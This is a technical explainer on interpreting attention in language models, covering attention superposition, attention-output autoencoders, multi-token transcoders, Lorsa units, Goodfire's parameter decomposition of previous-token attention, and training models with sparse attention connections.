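$$W_{OV} = w_1 r_1^\top + w_2 r_2^\top$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are perpendicular directions that it reads at the attended token, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are different directions that it writes. The line-width head might use the first pair for the length of a line and the second for the beginning of a year. Later layers could then read either one without consulting any other head, so the head would be polysemantic without superposition. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head works this way.

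Even in such a head, the jobs are not completely independent, because they share one softmax. If a query matches one token for the first job and another for the second, each job gets only part of the attention.

### One job in several heads

Attention superposition would make single heads harder to interpret. In an invented example of it, two heads can each write in only one direction, and the two directions are perpendicular. Head 1 writes in situations A and B, and head 2 writes in situations A and C.

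| Situation | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum | Head 1 minus head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | -1 |

A later layer can detect A by a sum above 1.5, B by a difference above 0.5, and C by a difference below -0.5. Two heads thus support three behaviours, as long as only one occurs at a time, because B and C together would look like A. A researcher who studied only head 1 would see an unexplained mixture of A and B.

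*Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, reported significant evidence that real models spread behaviours over several heads. The team trained features to imitate an attention layer and let each feature draw on all the layer's heads. When they limited each feature to a single head, the imitation usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The single-head features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. However, a feature that can mix several attention patterns is more flexible, so it might fit better even if the model does not spread its behaviours over heads.

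Another estimate comes from He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. They trained a replacement for each attention layer of Pythia-160M and counted how many original heads it took to supply more than 90% of each learned unit's output. It took one head for about half the units, two for a quarter and three or more for the rest. Elsewhere, the paper gives about 25% as the share of units spread over several heads, not the half that these counts imply. Both figures describe units in the replacement, which may combine heads in ways that the original model does not.

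By May 2026, Anthropic's researchers were more cautious. Luger and colleagues suspect that attention superposition exists but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. They would like to see a behaviour that is hard to understand from any single head but clear from several together. The heads that help Claude 3.5 Haiku break lines don't qualify, because each is interpretable on its own. Luger and colleagues also doubt whether the toy models of attention superposition, including Anthropic's, capture anything that happens in real heads.

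*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents behaviours that several heads of a small language model compute together. The paper reserves the term "attention head superposition" for a layer that distributes its computations across a smaller number of heads, and notes that heads can share work without this happening.

Anthropic and Goodfire therefore disagree mainly about what would count as an example of superposition. Goodfire's clearest case, attention to recent tokens, involves most heads in a layer, but one of those heads shows the behaviour plainly by itself, so the case would not meet Anthropic's standard. It does not meet Goodfire's own definition either, because it is a single behaviour shared by several heads. There is good evidence that several heads can contribute to the same behaviour, but the evidence that heads implement more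 behaviours than there are heads, as in the table, is still indirect.

### Autoencoders on attention outputs

If heads are the wrong units, one option is to train better ones. The three main methods differ most in how they treat the attention pattern.

| Method | What one unit does | Where its attention pattern comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | Describes part of what the layer writes at one position | The original heads |
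| Multi-token transcoder | Reads a feature at earlier positions and writes one direction | A learned mixture of the original heads' patterns |
| Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) | Reads one direction and writes one direction | New query and key matrices |

An attention-output SAE is an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the sum of what all the heads in a layer write. Before the ReLU, and apart from constant terms, the activation of feature $i$ at position $q$ is

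$$\sum_h \sum_{k \le q} A^h_{qk}\; w_i^\top W_{OV}^h\, x_k$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's encoder direction. Each term is the contribution of one head and one attended token. A feature can therefore draw on several heads, and researchers can see which ones supplied it in a given text.

Jermyn and colleagues found that these features were broadly interpretable and included features for induction and for succession, such as going from one day of the week to the next. In attribution graphs, the features showed at which layer and position attention had moved information. They helped less than the researchers had expected, because a reader could often guess them from the rest of the graph. They also do not show why the heads attended where they did. Kamath and colleagues found that the SAEs' errors build up from layer to layer.

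A related experiment suggests that behaviours may be spread over layers as well as heads. Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on the heads' value vectors in an 18-layer model. A single SAE for layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs to reach the same error. The researchers chose these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, so other pairs of layers may have less in common.

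### Multi-token transcoders

A multi-token transcoder predicts a layer's output from the residual stream before the layer. An encoder first finds features at every position. Each feature then moves between positions according to its own mixture of the original attention patterns, and a decoder writes the result. For query position $q$, the prediction is

$$\hat{h}_q = \sum_i d_i \sum_{k\le q}\Big(\sum_h c_{ih}\,A^h_{qk} + c_{i0}\,I_{qk}\Big)\,a_i^k$$

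where $a_i^k$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the key position and $d_i$ is the direction it writes. The learned numbers $c_{ih}$ set how much the feature uses each head. The matrix $I$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its term lets a feature act on the present token without moving.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features, many of which had clean attention patterns. One feature attended to whatever broke a regularity, such as an occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on the known induction heads, and several often used nearly the same mixture of heads. Other features attended to the present token and negatively to the previous one, which no ordinary head can do because attention weights are positive. The researchers did not know what these features were for but suggested that they might detect changes from one token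 to the next.

A transcoder feature includes both what moves and how it moves. To test whether the two should be learned together, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version in which an ordinary SAE chose the features and the transcoder learned only how to move them. This version did slightly better than the original when very few features were active and the error was high, but otherwise it did about as well or much worse. Its features were also harder to interpret. This suggests that models do not first choose a general set of features and then route them independently.

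These comparisons show which version of a transcoder fits better, but not how well a whole model works when transcoders replace its attention layers. The transcoders' errors also build up from layer to layer. Since a transcoder reuses the original attention patterns, it can show which heads move a feature but not why those heads attend to the tokens they do.

### Lorsa and complete replacement models

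He and colleagues designed Lorsa to learn new attention patterns as well. Each unit is a small attention head that reads one direction $v_i$ and writes one direction $o_i$:

$$z_i(q) = \sum_{k\le q} A^{(i)}_{qk}\; v_i^\top x_k, \qquad \hat{h}_q = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_i(q)\; o_i$$

At each position, only the $K$ units with the largest $z_i$ contribute. Each term in $z_i$ is one earlier token's contribution to the unit, combining the token's attention weight with what the unit reads from it.

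In Pythia-160M, Lorsa replaces the 12 heads of a layer with about 6,000 units, of which 64 are active at a position. In Llama-3.1-8B, it replaces 32 heads with about 32,000 units, of which 128 are active. There are far fewer attention patterns than units, because units share query and key matrices in groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama. Each layer therefore has 96 different patterns in Pythia and 256 in Llama.

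He and colleagues measured the share of variance in a layer's output that Lorsa failed to explain:

| Query and key matrices | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| Random at the start, then trained | 11.3% |
| Copied from the original heads, then trained | 11.2% |
| Copied from the original heads and kept fixed | 12.4% |

The new attention patterns improve the fit by only about one percentage point, so most of Lorsa's accuracy does not depend on changing where the heads attend. These figures measure the fit to a layer's output, not the model's predictions, and an 11% error could matter more when researchers replace several layers in a row.

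Lorsa's units seem about as easy to interpret as SAE features. He et al. had GPT-4o describe both and then use the descriptions to predict their activity in other texts. Lorsa scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and SAEs in 3, while the other 15 showed no significant difference. Both methods left most of their units inactive despite attempts to adjust the training.

The units can divide a task quite finely. To complete "36+62=", Llama-3.1-8B must have information about both numbers at the final position. Three units carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. In Pythia, one unit performs induction only for the word "you", a task the original model divides almost equally between two induction heads.

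The ICLR 2026 version of He and colleagues' paper adds induction units that work on characters instead of whole tokens. It also describes an early attempt to replace all of a toy transformer with sparse parts, which revealed clean circuits.

A complete replacement model applies this idea by using Lorsa for a language model's attention layers and transcoders for its MLPs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users build such attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, with each Lorsa unit as a separate node. For each unit, the site lists the query features, key features and feature pairs that contributed most to its attention, so a reader can see what the unit copied and why it attended where it did.

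However, that explanation applies to the replacement's attention scores. Lorsa has its own query and key matrices, so a feature pair that matters in the replacement may not matter in Qwen. Neuronpedia doesn't report how closely the complete replacement reproduces Qwen's predictions, so researchers should confirm an interesting graph by intervening on the original model.

### When simpler outputs give more pieces

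All three methods restrict each unit to writing a single direction. This suits a behaviour like completing a specific phrase, but an ordinary induction head can copy many different tokens. Luger and colleagues object that such methods split a behaviour like this copying into many features, when it might be better understood as one.

In Pythia, He and colleagues found separate units that perform induction for "ve", for last names, for abbreviations and for whatever follows "and" or "with". Each unit's description is simple, but a reader may not realise that the units belong to a single mechanism.

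It is also unclear how many directions a better unit should have. Jermyn and colleagues grouped their transcoder features by the mixture of heads each feature used. The group sizes varied smoothly, with no natural boundary between the many small groups they had expected for fixed phrases and the few large ones they had expected for copying.

The opposite problem is that nobody has made the query and key side simple enough. Lorsa lost much of its accuracy when He and colleagues gave its queries and keys fewer dimensions than those of the original heads, or used fewer sets of query and key matrices than the layer had heads. A Lorsa unit therefore has a simple output but an attention score as complicated as an ordinary head's.

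Jermyn and colleagues tried to simplify this side directly with QK diagonalisation. They trained matched pairs of features to reproduce a head's attention pattern, using the score

$$s(q,k) \approx \sum_i a_i(q)\, b_i(k)$$

where query feature $i$ interacts only with key feature $i$. The singular vectors of $W_{QK}$ already give an exact sum of $d_{\text{head}}$ such terms, so the method helps only if far fewer are active at once. The researchers could not get a reasonably accurate pattern that way. About a thousand induction features did nearly all the work, and adding more features did not help. Some of these induction features were easy to read, including one for surnames and one for syllables that start with C or K.

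Luger and colleagues think many good units may need two to six dimensions, a size researchers have interpreted before. Others may need nearly as many dimensions as a whole head has. The answer-selection head could be one of these, since it seems to do a single job but matches many kinds of relevant content.

An earlier experiment by Jermyn and colleagues tried to let training choose the number of dimensions. They replaced a layer with a much larger number of ordinary heads and penalised each head by

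$$\big(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_*\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1$$

where the nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. To see why this penalty is attractive, let $\beta$ be 0.75 and let every singular value be 1. Two unrelated skip-trigrams, which each match one pair of tokens and write one direction, cost $4^{0.75} \approx 2.8$ in the same head but only 2 in separate heads. The penalty therefore separates them.

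An induction head that can match in 10 directions and copy in 10 others has a penalty of $100^{0.75} \approx 32$. Splitting it into one simple head for every combination would take 100 heads, with a total penalty of 100, so minimizing the penalty keeps the head whole.

Jermyn and colleagues found some heads for particular skip-trigrams and others that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. They suspected their training setup was the cause and still thought the approach could probably work.

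### Cutting the weights into pieces

Adversarial parameter decomposition, which Goodfire calls VPD, does not train a substitute for the attention layer. It writes each weight matrix of the original model as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Piece $c$ reads the direction $v_c$ and writes the direction $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$, which training keeps small, makes the sum exact. The singular value decomposition has the same form, but VPD can use more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, and the pieces don't have to be perpendicular. Training chooses the pieces by their effect on the model's output.

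The central idea of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* is that most pieces should be unnecessary for any particular token. A separate network predicts the importance $g_c$ of each piece at each position, from 0 to 1. VPD then multiplies each piece by a number $m_c$:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A piece with an importance of 1 must stay fully on, while a piece with an importance of 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1 and the model's predictions should hardly change. The remainder $\Delta$ always counts as unimportant. Training penalises high importance so that as few pieces as possible have to stay on.

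VPD applies this requirement to every combination of strengths, because it would be easy to meet for just one. For example, if two pieces have equal and opposite effects, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so neither piece is unnecessary. VPD tests random combinations as well as adversarial ones, which it finds by searching for the strengths that do the most damage.

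The same requirement discourages needlessly narrow pieces. If VPD split one mechanism into copies for different contexts and marked only the copy for the current context as important, the others could be switched on too, which would make the output much too large. Across four runs, the number of pieces allowed varied eightfold, but the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For transcoders trained on the same model, the number in use rose roughly in proportion to the number allowed.

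Goodfire applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. The main decomposition used 9,972 pieces, an average of 205 of which mattered at any one position. The table shows how well the model predicted text without $\Delta$. The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same error.

| Pieces kept | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
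|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The pieces add up to nearly the original model, but the small selection meant to explain each prediction loses a noticeable amount of performance. It does even worse in the adversarial test, which searches for damaging strengths. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.84 after 80, and 25.26 after 160. The researchers describe the decomposition as not at all robust to such long searches, but argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable. By the method's own standard, some pieces marked as unimportant still matter in combination.

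### From weight pieces to attention scores

A layer's query matrix contains the query matrices of all its heads, stacked on top of one another, and the same goes for its key matrix. A piece of $W_Q$ therefore reads one direction in the residual stream but can add a different vector to the query of each head. If $u_c^h$ is the part of the piece that belongs to head $h$, the head's QK circuit becomes a sum over pairs:

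$$W_{QK}^h \approx \sum_{c,c'} v_c\,\big((u_c^h)^\top u_{c'}^h\big)\, v_{c'}^\top$$

where $c$ runs over query pieces and $c'$ over key pieces. With rotary position encoding, the rotation goes between $u_c^h$ and $u_{c'}^h$. The contribution of one pair to the attention score is then

$$\frac{(v_c^\top x_q)\,\big((u_c^h)^\top R_{k-q}\,u_{c'}^h\big)\,(v_{c'}^\top x_k)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Only the middle factor depends on the head and on the distance between the tokens. Suppose the query position has a component of 2 along $v_c$, the key position has a component of 3 along $v_{c'}$, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is 64. If the middle factor is 4 in one head, 1 in another and 0 in a third, the same pair adds 3 to the first head's score, 0.75 to the second's and nothing to the third's. Therefore, one interaction can explain a behaviour in several heads.

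The second layer of Goodfire's model, which the researchers call layer 1, had 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces in use. That makes 720 query-key pairs per head, far fewer than the 10,000 in the earlier example with SAE features. Most of the pieces had some weight in every head. The researchers consider this only weak evidence that heads work together, because a piece could have weight in a head without doing anything useful there.

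### Attention to recent tokens across heads

The clearest result in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concerns previous-token attention. Head 1.1 gave about 60% of its attention to the previous token, but several other heads in the same layer also gave that token a substantial share. A conventional analysis would probably label 1.1 the previous-token head and ignore the others.

The largest query piece, number 316, and the largest key piece, number 329, were important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions. Together they raised the scores of nearby tokens in several heads, but their effect was weak or negative at longer distances. Because both pieces are nearly always active, their contribution depends mostly on the distance between the tokens.

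Two interventions supported this explanation. When the researchers removed query piece 316 from the model, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect on the average pattern. When the researchers subtracted only the contribution of pieces 316 and 329 from the attention scores in individual prompts, attention to recent tokens disappeared across the same heads.

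The subtraction is the more specific test, because piece 316 also takes part in another behaviour. Piece 316 and key piece 119, which responds to punctuation, newlines and some common words, together direct attention to boundaries in the text. Some heads attend to boundaries a few tokens back, while head 1.4 can attend to much earlier ones.

A model may divide attention to the previous token among several heads because together they can copy more information about that token than one head can. Each head can read at most 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. Consistent with this explanation, the heads' OV circuits mostly read from different parts of the residual stream. But the overlap was close to what the researchers expected by chance, or slightly below it, and they call the evidence weak.

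In a third example, with less general pieces, query piece 308 responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts, mostly in head 1.3, with one key piece for "it" and another that responds mainly to "there" and "here". The query piece is also active for the verb in "she is", but it usually matters only when one of the matching words came earlier. The match is rather crude, as a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

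*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls this perhaps the first satisfying decomposition of attention computations that involve several heads. The previous-token result justifies some of that confidence, because the weights explain the behaviour and interventions had the predicted effect. But the researchers measured the interventions' effect on attention, not on the model's text predictions, and they studied only three behaviours in one layer.

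The small scale leaves much else untested. A four-layer model has few of the middle layers in which attention often depends on information that earlier heads have copied, and its texts were at most 512 tokens long. Nobody has shown that the number of pieces stays manageable in a large model, or that the adversarial training still works there. A behaviour like answer selection might require so many pairs of simple pieces that the reader again has to work out which ones belong together. Goodfire has a method for grouping pieces but rarely used it in this study.

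Like a singular vector, a piece can have two unrelated meanings, one for its direction and one for the opposite direction. The researchers saw signs of this in some decompositions and added a penalty on how often each piece is important, to make VPD more likely to split such pieces.

### Training a model to use fewer connections

Instead of finding better units for an existing model, one can change the model so that less attention needs explaining. Draye and colleagues proposed this in December 2025. Their method adds a gate $G_{qk}$, either 0 or 1, to every permitted query-key pair:

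$$h_q = \sum_{k\le q} G_{qk}\,A_{qk}\,W_{OV}\,x_k, \qquad P(G_{qk}=1) = \sigma(\text{query} \cdot \text{key})$$

where $\sigma$ turns the dot product into a probability. A closed gate blocks the token completely, whereas softmax alone would always leave it a small weight. The remaining weights do not have to sum to 1, so a head can write nothing by closing all its gates. It no longer needs an attention sink for that purpose.

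Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction error below a chosen limit. The pressure to close gates grows while the error is below the limit and eases when it rises above. The method starts from the weights of an existing model, so researchers do not have to train one from scratch.

| Model | Connections kept | Original error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
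| GPT-2 | 0.22% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.44% | 2.25 | 2.29 |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. An increase of 0.02 in the error corresponds to about 2% higher perplexity, and an increase of 0.04 to about 4%. OLMo also kept most of its performance on a range of standard tests. The sparse models predict slightly worse than the originals, and the comparison may understate the difference. They received additional training that the originals did not, and some of it might have improved their predictions if there had been no penalty.

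In a text of 64 tokens, the sparse GPT-2 uses fewer than ten connections per head on average. To see whether this sparsity made the model's behaviour easier to explain, Draye and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads that preserved 90% of its preference for the right answer. Copying a letter from a repeated sequence required 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse version, and the attention patterns of those 9 looked more clearly like induction. Across four other tests in GPT-2 and OLMo, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

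Links between features also became simpler. In ten attribution graphs from GPT-2, it took on average 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the influence along an edge. Draye and colleagues did not repeat this analysis for OLMo because training the necessary transcoders would have been too expensive.

Sparse training reduces the number of connections to explain, but it does not simplify the heads. A remaining connection may still depend on a polysemantic head or on many feature pairs. Researchers also have to check whether an explanation of the sparse model holds for the original, unless the sparse model is the one people will use.
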